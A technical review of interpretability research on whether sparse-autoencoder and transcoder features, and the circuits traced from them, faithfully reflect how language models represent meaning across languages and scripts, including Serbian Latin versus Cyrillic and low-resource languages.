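The way Karne chose the features favours English and Russian. Every feature had to fire on the English original, so it should fire more often on a rewording of that sentence than on a version not used in the selection. The Russian original has the same advantage, because it is a rewording of the Russian paraphrase, which was also used in the selection. Serbian does not, so Karne treats the gap between Serbian and the other two as an upper limit on the effect of language. The fourfold difference between Serbian and English at layer 53 probably overstates that effect. Choosing features by their activity on Serbian and Russian, then testing them on English, would show by how much.

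The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem because neither Serbian version was used to select the features, and the two texts used instead included one in Latin letters and one in Cyrillic.

Measuring only the last token also affects the miss rate. The "mice" feature may have fired on the Serbian word for mice in the middle of the sentence and stopped before the end, in which case an auditor who looks at every token would have seen it. Karne tried averaging or taking the maximum over all tokens, but only the last-token method cleanly separated related from unrelated sentences, so we don't know the miss rate for whole sentences. The problem affects both scripts, but perhaps not equally, since the Cyrillic versions average 45 tokens and the Latin ones 39.5, which puts the middle of a Cyrillic sentence slightly further from its last token.

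Misses are also scored yes or no, so an activation just below a feature's threshold counts the same as none. A different feature may have fired instead, as happens in absorption. Karne acknowledges this but did not examine which features replaced the missing ones. If a close substitute usually fires, the dictionary still represents the concept, but a monitor that tracks only the original feature would miss it.

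Tokenization could contribute too. The Gemma tokenizer uses 1.24 tokens per word for the English sentences, 1.88 for Russian, 1.98 for Serbian Latin and 2.26 for Serbian Cyrillic. As noted earlier, token counts hardly affect the overlap between the Serbian scripts, but Karne didn't repeat the check for miss rates. Russian and Serbian Latin have similar token counts, so tokenization is unlikely to explain much of the difference in their miss rates.

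Either the model or the dictionary could cause features to miss Serbian Cyrillic more often than the Latin version. Gemma may represent the meaning of a sentence more weakly when it is written in Cyrillic. Or it may represent both versions equally well but along slightly different directions, and the dictionary may have learned only the direction that is common in its training text. Karne kept both the model and the dictionaries fixed and didn't test the original activations with a classifier, so the miss rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

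Karne considers a third possibility but doesn't claim to have shown it. Later layers prepare the next token, which has to be in the right language and script. A concept could therefore be equally clear in both scripts halfway through the model, then be replaced by script-specific information near the end. If so, a miss at layer 53 wouldn't mean that the model had failed to represent the sentence's meaning. The nearly equal miss rates at layer 16 fit this explanation.

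### Larger models respond more alike to the two scripts

Comparing models of different sizes gives some indirect evidence about the cause. In the earlier study of 30 sentences, Karne used dictionaries with 65,536 features for five Gemma 3 models. In the larger study, Karne repeated the miss-rate test on two smaller models, with 16,384 features each time. The table combines results from both studies. The miss rates come from the deepest layer tested, about 85% of the way through each model, and all use labels from the same language model, so the figures for the 27B model differ slightly from those above.

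| Model size | Overlap, same sentence in both scripts | Overlap, unrelated sentences | Misses, Serbian Latin | Misses, Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.42 | – | – |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.32 | 49.4% | 58.2% |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.23 | 27.9% | 37.3% |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 22.3% | 30.3% |

In the smallest model (270M), the same Serbian sentence in two scripts shares only slightly more features than two unrelated sentences do, so most of the overlap must come from features that fire on nearly any Serbian text. The difference between matched and unrelated sentences is five times as large in the largest model. The study's claim that a change of script matters less than a paraphrase holds only for the larger models. In the 270M model, paraphrases within either script overlap more (0.60–0.63) than the same sentence in the two scripts does.

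The miss rates in Serbian roughly halve between the 1B and the 27B model, while those for English paraphrases stay between 6% and 10%. This suggests that much of the problem in small models is how they represent Serbian. If the main problem were too few features in the dictionary, we might expect the miss rates to rise with model size, because a larger model has more concepts to fit into the same 16,384 features. The evidence is weak, since the test uses different features in each model and the uncertainty for the 1B model is large (44% to 74% for Cyrillic). It also doesn't explain the misses that remain at 27B.

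### Grammatical features shared across languages

Finding that the same features fire across languages doesn't show that the model uses them to carry the same information. Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether it does for grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense in up to 23 languages. They used Llama-3-8B, whose training text is more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for all 23 languages. They trained the SAEs for both models on the Pile, so the dictionary for Aya-23-8B was learned mostly from English text even though the model was not.

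For each concept and language, researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept from a language model's activations. For example, one probe might detect whether a Turkish sentence contains a plural noun. The researchers then estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to each probe's answer and kept the 32 most influential features. For some concepts, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 of the languages studied that mark it.

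Brinkmann and colleagues then used *ablation*, which means removing a feature's contribution to measure its effect. They called a feature multilingual if it was among the most influential for a concept in at least two languages. Removing all the multilingual features from Llama-3-8B reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which is close to guessing. Removing only the quarter that were influential in the most languages reduced it to 64%, so this small set accounted for most of the drop. Removing features that mattered in only one language reduced accuracy much less.

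This is stronger evidence than overlap because the probes read the model's full activations, including what the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If Llama represented Turkish plurals mainly through a direction that the English-trained dictionary lacked, removing the shared features should have left the Turkish probe mostly unaffected. The reported averages could still hide a few such languages. A large change to the activations could also disrupt a probe for reasons unrelated to grammar, but this is less likely because removing single-language features had a smaller effect.

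Shared features also affected what the model wrote. The researchers raised a single feature well above its usual activation while Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation, usually without changing its other grammatical properties, but it sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe seemed to have little effect on the model's output.

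The amount of sharing was similar in Llama and Aya. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a model trained mostly on English can learn grammatical concepts as general as those of a multilingual model. That may be true, but both dictionaries were trained on the same mostly English text, which would favour features that English also uses. If Aya has separate directions for grammar that English lacks, such as Finnish-style case systems, these dictionaries were unlikely to learn them.

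### Features for a single language

A dictionary trained mainly on English also contains features for other languages. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for these features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B using Gemma Scope, and in Llama 3.1 8B using Llama Scope. They point out that neither set of SAEs was trained on a carefully chosen multilingual corpus.

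Each feature's score was its average activation on one language minus its average on nine others, using the same 100 sentences in every language. One feature in the smaller Gemma model had an average activation of 16.5 on Chinese, 4.7 on Japanese, 2.5 on Korean and zero on English. For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest.

To test what these features do, they removed the part of the activation that lies along a feature's direction:

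$$h' = h - u\,(u^{\top}h)$$

where $u$ is the feature's direction scaled to length one. Removing the top two features for a language raised the prediction loss a lot for that language and little for the others. In French, removing both features sometimes did more damage than the two separate removals added together. The separation wasn't perfect, though. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, and removing it harmed both.

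Language-specific features depend on context as well as on the word itself. When Deng and colleagues put a Spanish phrase in front of a French or Korean noun, the Spanish features became more active on the noun and the features for its own language became less active. The effect was stronger in deeper layers. The model seems to use these features to track the passage's language.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* extends the search to 15 languages. Its main test used Llama 3.2 1B and the EleutherAI dictionaries, whose training text is mainly in five Western European languages. The researchers also tested Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, whose training text is mostly English. They looked for features that fire on more than 10% of tokens and at least 98% of texts in one language, and less than half as often in any other.

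Only 540 of the two million features in the Llama dictionaries met these conditions, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were more common in the early and middle layers. This fits the Serbian results, where overlap in meaning is highest in the lower-middle layers.

The researchers subtracted a fixed amount of each feature's direction at every token instead of deleting the features. The model became much worse at predicting text in the target language and only slightly worse in most others. English was an exception, as it was in *LangFIR*. The researchers suspect that dictionaries have many narrow English features because English dominates their training text, and that few of these features fire often enough to pass the selection rule.

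A dictionary trained on so little Korean or Thai can still learn features for those languages because a general feature for Korean can fire on almost every Korean token. Suppose Korean makes up one token in 10,000 of the training text. A general Korean feature could then fire once in 10,000 tokens, while a concept that occurs once in 10,000 Korean tokens would appear in Korean only once in 100 million. General language features are therefore the easiest to learn from a rare language, and finding them doesn't show that the dictionary also has features for narrower concepts in that language.

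The labels in this study also show that a feature's strongest examples can be misleading. Some of the Korean features have descriptions about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But the study selected only features that fire on at least 98% of the texts in a language, and most Korean texts have nothing to do with King Sejong. The descriptions probably fit only the texts on which the features fire most strongly.

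The scores for the study's labels also support this. When another language model used the labels to predict where features would fire, 85% of its positive predictions were correct, but it found only 64% of the cases where the features fired. The researchers attribute the missed cases to labels that describe the strongest examples and leave out weaker activity, which is sometimes in other languages. Karne's features, by contrast, failed to fire where the label suggested they would.

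### Why did romanised text give a different result?

The large overlap between the Serbian scripts seems to conflict with the results of Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026). In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, they converted text from several languages into Latin letters and ran both versions through Gemma-2-2B. The features they associated with a language in its own script overlapped little with those for the converted text. The converted text's overlap with English features was close to zero, so the model didn't simply process the converted text as English.

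Karne attributes the difference to how natural the text is. Serbs write in both scripts, so the model's training data includes both. Romanised text is often artificial, so it may differ from the training data in more than spelling. This explanation is plausible for languages that people rarely romanise, but less so for Hindi, which many people type in Latin letters.

More basically, the studies count different features. Karne compared all the features active on a sentence. Verma and colleagues compared only features associated with a particular language, which they selected with the entropy method of the 15-language study. Such features, like those for the look of Hindi or Russian text, are the ones we would expect to change with the script. Suppose two versions of a sentence share 15 features for its meaning, and each also has three unique features for its language and script. The overlap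 is 15 out of 21, or 0.71, by Karne's method, and zero if we count only the language features.

The selection method may also partly explain the near-zero overlap with English. If it keeps only features specific to one language, the features for English and for another language in the same run can't overlap. Model size could also matter, since the Serbian scripts overlap less in small Gemma models, but their overlap of 0.54 in the 1B model suggests that size isn't the main reason.

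The results for romanised text therefore don't contradict the evidence that features recognise the same meaning across languages. Testing whether this holds for romanised text would require comparing either all active features, or the miss rates of features that respond to meaning, on native-script and romanised versions of the same sentences.

### Does reliability fall as a language becomes rarer?

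The miss rates fit this idea, since they rise as Karne's estimates of the amount of web text fall. Averaged over the four layers, they were 10.1% for English, 15.3% for Russian, 22.2% for Serbian Latin and 26.1% for Serbian Cyrillic. But the selection of features favoured English and Russian, so the difference between the two Serbian scripts is the best evidence.

Rarity can explain that difference only if Cyrillic is less common than Latin script in the training text. The only figure Karne cites is the 2016 estimate that 70% of Serbian is in Latin script. Croatian and Bosnian give another reason to expect this, because their speakers and Serbian speakers understand one another, and people write both languages mainly in Latin script. A model can learn much of what it needs for Serbian in Latin script from Croatian web pages, which help less with Cyrillic.

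These findings don't establish the miss rate for a low-resource language such as Yoruba. Tiny Aya's many broadly active features suggest that such languages also share features with others, but the studies that tested what features respond to used mostly high-resource languages. Serbian is fairly rare on the web, but it is closely related to Russian, so features that work in Russian are more likely to work in Serbian too. Yoruba has no such relative among the languages that dominate the web, so its miss rates could be considerably higher.

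## How can a missing feature make a traced circuit misleading?

Suppose a feature that works in English is missing from the dictionary for Serbian text, or exists but doesn't fire. The attribution graph of a Serbian prompt then has to account for the model's output in some other way, and it can go wrong in three ways:

- *False sharing*: English features that partly match the activation fire instead, so the two languages seem to have more in common than they do.
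- *False separation*: one feature stands for a concept and a language together, so the languages seem to have less in common than they do.
- *Disappearance*: part of the mechanism ends up in error nodes or drops out of the graph.

All three can happen even if the model represents Serbian well and the tokenizer keeps its words whole.

### False sharing

Take a Serbian sentence about *slava*, the feast day of a family's patron saint. Suppose the model represents it with three directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others: $c$ for holidays in general, $l$ for the Serbian language and $r$ for what is particular to *slava*. The activation is

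$$h = 2c + l + 2r$$

and its squared length is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. The dictionary has features for $c$ and $l$ but none for $r$. It does have a feature for family feasts, learned from English text:

$$e = 0.6r + 0.8u$$

Here $u$ is a fourth direction, at right angles to the rest, for things found only at English-speaking family feasts.

In a simple encoder, each feature's activation is the dot product of its direction with $h$. The feature for $c$ then fires at 2, the one for $l$ at 1, and $e$ at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The reconstruction is

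$$\hat{h} = 2c + l + 1.2e = 2c + l + 0.72r + 0.96u$$

The squared error is 1.28² + 0.96² = 2.56, so the dictionary explains 71.6% of the squared length. Without $e$ it would explain only 55.6%, so training to reduce the error favors activating $e$ here.

Now suppose the English translation uses the words "family feast", which the model represents with $c$ and $e$. The dictionary's active features are $c$, $l$ and $e$ in Serbian and $c$ and $e$ in English, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 2/3. But the model uses $c$, $l$ and $r$ in Serbian, so the true overlap is 1/4.

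The graph's edges are misleading too. The error node carries the remainder, $1.28r - 0.96u$. A later feature that detects $c + u$ would get 2 from $c$, 0.96 from $e$ and −0.96 from the error node. The total of 2 is correct, but the graph shows the English feature contributing to it even though the Serbian activation contains no $u$. A later feature that detects $r$ would get 0.72 from $e$ and 1.28 from the error node, so most of its input would have no traceable cause.

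False sharing can depend on a feature's activation threshold. If $e$ needed an input of at least 1.5 to fire, it would stay inactive on the Serbian sentence. The measured overlap would then fall to 1/3, close to the true value, even though the reconstruction error would rise from 28.4% to 44.4%.

### False separation

Now take a Serbian sentence about an ordinary holiday, with the activation $2c + l$. A dictionary can rebuild it exactly in two ways. It can use the separate features $c$ and $l$, or a single fused feature for "holiday in Serbian":

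$$f = \frac{2c + l}{\sqrt{5}}$$

The separate features and the fused feature both give zero error, but the fused feature has a lower sparsity penalty. Only one feature is active instead of two, and the total activation is about 2.24 instead of 2 + 1 = 3. The overlap with the same English prompt is 1/3 with separate features, because $c$ is active in both languages, but 0 with the fused feature, even though the model hasn't changed.

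This requires the general holiday feature to stay inactive on the Serbian sentence, and training can produce this behavior. If the feature's detector is $c - 2l$, its input is 2 for the English activation $2c$ and 0 for the Serbian activation $2c + l$.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, describes almost the same effect in a very small network. The network computes the absolute value of each input separately, and a transcoder normally learns this correctly. Olah then repeated one fixed input, with the first three values set to 1 and the rest to 0, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder's features for the three separate values stopped firing on that input, and it learned a feature for the exact combination instead, even though the network has no such feature.

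This happened only when data was repeated and training included a sparsity penalty. By analogy, a dictionary should be most likely to fuse a concept and a language into one feature when the two often occur together in its training text. If a corpus has little Yoruba and much of it is the same few passages, the dictionary might learn those passages instead of features that work in other Yoruba text. If the corpus has almost no Yoruba, false sharing is the greater risk.

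Dictionary size also matters, because fused features need a separate slot for each combination and a small dictionary has room for only a few. Ameisen and colleagues found that the features that make a model produce a given word became less general as their dictionaries grew, so a larger dictionary could reduce the error but increase false separation.

### Disappearance

If no feature fires for part of an activation, that part goes into an error node, which can't be traced back to the prompt. With ordinary transcoders, a missing feature in a chain like the seven Copenhagen features would therefore hide everything before it in the chain. This is less likely with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because one of its features can replace the whole chain.

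Pruning can also remove features. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes with the most influence on the output, up to about 80% of the total influence. They describe their thresholds as arbitrary. On one prompt, the default threshold kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70, while a 95% threshold kept 236 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.87.

Pruning is more likely to remove concepts that the dictionary covers badly. Suppose a drought feature carries 10% of the influence in an English graph, while twenty loosely related features carry 0.5% each in the Serbian graph. Pruning would almost certainly keep the English feature and would probably remove most of the twenty. A reader could then conclude that drought plays no part in the Serbian answer.

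CLTs can also skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a two-layer network that computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The first layer computes the two parts and the second combines them. The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features, according to a longer post on the same work. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

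The sparsity penalty causes this. It rises very little when an already active early feature also writes to later layers, but it rises more when another feature activates later. In a language model, this could hide the step that matters for multilingual claims. If the model turns *suša* into a general concept of drought in its middle layers, a CLT might connect the Serbian word directly to the Serbian output and leave the shared concept out of the graph.

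The evidence that this happens in real language models is less direct. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all contributions to the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while in graphs from ordinary transcoders they were spread fairly evenly across layers. The ordinary transcoders also had late-layer features for completing a software licence, and the CLT had no such features. But different groups trained the two sets of dictionaries, so some of the difference may come from training.

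### Other limitations of attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues say that their circuits are only partial descriptions, though they could still identify interesting mechanisms in the prompts they present. A Yoruba prompt is unfamiliar text for most dictionaries, and they warn that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with zero error on its training text might still compute a different function from the model's and have large errors on unfamiliar text.

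The graphs also keep attention patterns fixed and don't explain them, a limitation that applies to any language but matters especially for comparisons between languages. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Graphs for two languages could therefore look the same even if the model found the answer differently in each.

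The graph also leaves out inactive features by default, though a feature's failure to fire is sometimes what matters. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features that the names of well-known people normally suppress. If the Yoruba spelling of a famous person's name failed to suppress them, the graph would show these features but not that the suppression was missing. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts to find the inactive features that matter.

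### Which tests can separate the explanations?

The table lists the result each explanation predicts. The first column of predictions is for the case where the model uses the same feature in both languages and the dictionary has it.

| Test | Real sharing | False sharing | False separation | Disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error share on parallel prompts | Similar in both languages | Usually higher in the target language | Can be low in both | High if the mechanism is in error nodes, but not if the CLT skipped it |
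| Overlap of translations, compared with unrelated sentences | Much higher | Similar, if the English features fire on most text in the language | Little or no higher | Depends on which features remain |
| Intervention in the original model | Similar effects in both languages | Weaker or different effects in the target language | Removing the concept's direction affects both languages | Removing the graph's features has little effect |
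| Second dictionary trained on the target language | The shared feature remains | A new feature replaces the English one | Overlap may change with dictionary size and text | New features appear where the error was |
| Methods without a dictionary | Information transfers between languages | Transfers partly | Transfers, though the graphs look separate | Transfers, though the graph shows no path |

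### Error share by language

The easiest test is to give the model translations of the same prompts and compare how much of the activations, or of the influence on the output, the dictionary fails to explain in each language. In the *slava* example, the error is 28.4% in Serbian and zero in English. Published averages can't replace this comparison. Draye and colleagues trained their CLT for Llama on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, so its scores are weak evidence about Serbian.

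A higher error in Serbian can also come from the tokenizer or the model itself. Engels and colleagues identified a nonlinear error and found that it harms the model's predictions in proportion to its size. This error may also be larger in one language than in another. Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts for each language would help identify the cause.

Low error doesn't prove that the dictionary found the right features, either. Suppose the dictionary in the *slava* example also had a second English feature, $e' = 0.6r - 0.8u$. If $e$ and $e'$ both fire at 5/3, their English parts cancel and they rebuild $2r$ exactly. The error is then zero, even though the dictionary still has no feature for *slava*.

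Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same problem in artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, so high explained variance is least reliable as evidence that an SAE has recovered the rare ones.

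They also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.79 on explained variance, compared with 0.85 for normal ones, and 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90. In one version, the features weren't wholly random because they could move some way from their random starting directions. Even so, they scored almost as well as fully trained features on the usual metrics.

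Explained variance can also hide errors because of *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of a model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that they can put most of the variance along a single direction. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, which raises the score whatever happens to the rest. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

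$$\text{error on the rest} \approx \frac{\text{reported error}}{1 - w}$$

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. This may help explain why, in the study of spatial reasoning in a Qwen model, explained variance looked equally good in English and Chinese even though the squared errors differed greatly.

The effect could also distort a comparison between languages. Suppose the reported error is 1% in both English and Serbian, but the main direction accounts for 90% of the variance in English and 95% in Serbian. The error on the remaining variance is then 10% in English and 20% in Serbian. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the main direction is about 2.1 times the reported error. Normalisation makes the effect much smaller in some other public dictionaries.

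### Overlap compared with unrelated sentences

Comparing translations with unrelated sentences, as Karne did, shows how much of the overlap comes from features that fire on almost any text. These may include English features that fire on most Serbian text because the dictionary has no closer feature. If the overlap is 0.50 for translations and 0.45 for unrelated pairs, very little of it comes from shared meaning.

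The test doesn't detect false sharing between related meanings. The "family feast" feature $e$ fires on the Serbian sentence about *slava* and on its English translation, but not on an unrelated sentence about tax law. The test would therefore count $e$ as evidence of shared meaning, even though the model represents the two customs differently. Such cases are probably common, because the closest English feature will often have a similar meaning.

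A small difference between translations and unrelated pairs is just as hard to interpret, because the dictionary may have combined concepts with languages in single features, or the model itself may represent the languages separately.

### Interventions in the original model

A stronger test is to change the model's activations and see how its output changes. In the *slava* example, removing $e$ eliminates the English sentence's entire component along $e$, but in Serbian it reduces the component along $r$ by only 36%, from 2 to 1.28. If both languages used $e$, the effects should be more similar.

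Interventions can also reveal when two languages only appear separate in the graphs. If both languages use the direction $c$ for the holiday concept, removing it should damage the concept in both, even if the graphs have no feature in common. If removing it damages only the English answer, the model probably does handle the two languages separately.

Interventions that test a traced circuit have to be run in the original model. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran theirs in a version of Gemma 3 4B whose MLPs they had replaced with transcoders. Such experiments can show that features control the replacement model, but the original may work differently.

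Ameisen and colleagues intervene in the original model, but they caution that some confirmations are weak evidence. With attention patterns fixed, a direct edge between two features is nearly guaranteed to pass, because the intervention measures the same connection that the graph does. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, removing A will weaken B almost automatically, so the stronger test is whether C weakens too.

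On 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature, which is reasonably good on average. However, the model and its local replacement responded fairly similarly to a change one layer later and increasingly differently after that. The interventions also usually changed several features at once, over the range of layers with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to get.

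Even a large effect can mislead. In the *slava* example, removing $e$ leaves $-0.96u$ in the activation, which wasn't there before and might disrupt the output by itself. Delisle and Tan found a real case of this in SAEs that rebuilt the main direction from several features whose other parts cancelled out. Removing one feature stopped those parts from cancelling out. In four models, these other parts accounted for 88–100% of the damage from removing the most important features. So if a Serbian answer gets worse when we remove an English feature, that doesn't prove the model was using that feature.

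### A second dictionary trained on the target language

Researchers can also retrain the dictionary with Serbian text added and trace the same prompts again. The model and tokenizer don't change, so any difference between the graphs must come from the dictionary. If the new dictionary has a feature for $r$, and $e$ stops firing on the sentence about *slava*, the measured overlap falls from 2/3 to the correct 1/4. If the shared features stay the same, the first graph becomes more credible.

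Dictionaries differ even when they are trained on the same text. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, only 44–68% of all features had a close match in an SAE that differed only in its random start. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match. Removing the main direction from the activations before training fixed most of this mismatch for the most important features, but not for the dictionary as a whole. Anyone running the test should therefore also train a second copy of the original dictionary from a different random start, and count only the differences that go beyond those between the two copies.

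The new dictionary could also merge separate concepts into one feature if the Serbian text is repetitive, and it might still lack features for rare concepts. Varying the dictionary's size would help distinguish real separation from false, because only false separation should depend on size.

Compute and data are further obstacles. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes a billion tokens and about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. For a CLT with 5 million features for the 9B model, they estimate 3 billion tokens and 3,844 hours. Many low-resource languages don't have a billion tokens of text, though a small second dictionary for the errors may need less.

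### Methods that need no dictionary

Researchers can train a classifier on the model's activations, without using the dictionary, to recognise drought in English sentences and then test it on Serbian ones. If it works in Serbian but the English and Serbian graphs share no drought feature, false separation or disappearance is likely.

Classifiers can still produce false sharing. A classifier that learned the direction $e$ from English sentences would get an input of 1.2 from the *slava* activation, the same as the dictionary's feature, and might indicate a match. A classifier's success also shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may not use.

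Another option is to copy a whole activation from an English prompt into a Serbian one. For example, the English prompt could be about drought and the Serbian prompt about floods. If the model then answers in Serbian about drought, its later layers can use the English representation. The copied activation includes everything the dictionary missed, but it also includes the language, the topic and anything else the model represents there, so this test doesn't show which part had the effect.

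A more radical approach is to train models whose weights are mostly zero, so that no dictionary is needed. Researchers have extracted small circuits from such models for narrow tasks. But *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication of that work, presents evidence that these circuits don't match the models' computations either. The approach also requires training a new model, so it can't show how an existing one handles Serbian.

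## Do the multilingual circuits traced so far reflect the model or the dictionary?

For a few well-resourced languages, the circuits probably reflect the model. Researchers have changed shared features and got the answers the circuits predict, and experiments without a dictionary also show information passing between languages. It is less clear how much the languages share, because estimates depend on which features the dictionary has. There is much less evidence for low-resource languages.

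### The opposite of "small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes English, French and Chinese sentences that ask for the opposite of "small".

The three attribution graphs have a very similar structure. Features for smallness and for antonyms, which fire in all three languages, lead to features for largeness. Other features detect the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark and help select that language's word for "large".

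Lindsey and colleagues placed 27 features in the multilingual parts of these graphs. Twenty were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three pruned graphs, so comparing only the pruned graphs would reveal half as many shared features as comparing activations. The 27 features also don't show how common sharing is in general, because the researchers grouped them partly for firing in many languages.

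They then changed one part of the computation at a time in the original model:

- *Operation:* They suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- *Concept:* They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt.
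- *Language:* They replaced the early features that detect the language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

These swaps are good evidence against false sharing. The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, so the model's later layers must respond to the same directions in all three languages. The synonym swap started to work at about four times the features' normal activation in each language. If the English features only partly matched what the model uses in Chinese, the swap should have needed more strength in Chinese.

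However, the swaps don't show that the model uses only these features in French and Chinese. It might also have a French direction for antonyms that the dictionary missed. The antonym features also work partly by changing where the model attends, and the graphs omit this central step because they keep attention fixed.

The choice of examples could also make sharing between languages look more common than it is. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples come from those successes. Prompts in languages the dictionary covers badly would probably be among the failures.

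This experiment covered only English, French and Chinese. All three have a lot of text online, so the results are weak evidence about Yoruba.

### Sharing in larger models and the English default

To see how general the sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. They recorded which features fired anywhere in each paragraph, then compared the Jaccard overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Translations overlapped most in the middle layers, and more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially when Chinese was paired with English or French.

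Each model needs its own dictionary, so some of the difference between the two models could come from their dictionaries. But Karne found a similar trend across five Gemma models with dictionaries of the same width, which makes it more likely that model size has a real effect.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that English is the model's default output language. The shared features for largeness often connect more strongly to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages. Those words depend more on features for saying a word in a particular language.

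A dictionary could produce this pattern by itself. If it learned a shared feature mainly from English text, the feature's direction might include some English-specific content, like the "family feast" feature in the *slava* example. We therefore need evidence from outside the dictionary to tell whether the default belongs to the model. The layer map later in this section provides some.

### Models trained on different language mixes

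Harrasse and colleagues asked whether a model needs a dominant language to develop shared features. They trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on text that was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Another model was trained on equal amounts of those four languages and no English. They also trained 4-layer models on children's stories and included Llama-3.2-1B for comparison.

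Each 12-layer model trained on about 3.55 billion tokens. In the most English-heavy mix, only about 89 million of these were Arabic, but the model still predicted Arabic text fairly well. The CLTs trained on about 200 million tokens, balanced across the five languages at around 40 million each.

To measure how evenly a feature fires across languages, Harrasse and colleagues counted the sequences in each language on which it was active at least once. Each sequence was 16 tokens long. If $A_l$ is the count for language $l$, the language's share is

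$$p_l = \frac{A_l}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}}$$

and the *multilingual score* is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

A feature that fires equally often in all five languages scores 1. For a feature with 96% of its active sequences in one language and 1% in each of the others, the score is

$$\frac{-0.96\ln 0.96 - 4 \times 0.01\ln 0.01}{\ln 5} = \frac{0.039 + 0.184}{1.609} \approx 0.14$$

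Here are some other cases:

| Where the feature fires | Multilingual score |
|---|---|
| Equally often in all five languages | 1 |
| 24% in each of four languages and 4% in Arabic | 0.93 |
| Equally often in four languages and never in Arabic | 0.86 |
| Equally often in two languages | 0.43 |
| 96% in one language and 1% in each of the others | 0.14 |
| In only one language | 0 |

So a feature that never fires in Arabic can still score 0.86. A high average score shows that most of the languages share features, but it could hide poor coverage of one.

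The score also counts a feature's weak activations as much as its strong ones. To reduce this problem, Harrasse and colleagues calculated a second version using only the 100 sequences on which each feature fires most strongly. These scores were lower but followed a similar pattern across layers.

### How sharing changes across layers

In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. This included the model trained without English, where the score peaked at layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B showed a similar rise and fall, apart from a jump in its last layer that the researchers suspect comes from how they trained its CLT. The 4-layer models showed no such pattern.

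This is good evidence that shared features can develop without English. It's weaker evidence for the paper's claim that sharing is a fundamental property of the architecture, because the 12-layer models all have the same architecture and the 4-layer models behaved differently.

The low scores in the first and late layers also need careful interpretation. Many features in the first layer respond to a single token, and most tokens belong mainly to one language. The average weights each feature's score by how often the feature fires, so in the late layers it depends heavily on a few very active features.

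For example, suppose a late layer has five language features, each firing on every token in its language and nowhere else, and 1,000 multilingual features that each score 0.9 and fire on 0.1% of tokens. If the five languages have equal amounts of text, the two groups have the same total weight, and the average score is 0.45. A late layer can therefore score low even when most of its features are multilingual.

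Harrasse and colleagues did find such language features by looking for features that fire on at least 3% of all tokens and have at least half their active sequences in one language. A few, mostly in the late layers, fired on 50–100% of the tokens in their language. The attribution graphs connected these to the input tokens and to early features, which suggests that the model identifies the language early and uses this later to choose its words.

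To test this, the researchers set the late features for one language to zero and added those for another, using activations from a translated prompt. Words in the new language moved much higher in the model's ranking of possible next words. The researchers usually had to change other features too, or try several intervention strengths, to make the right word rank first.

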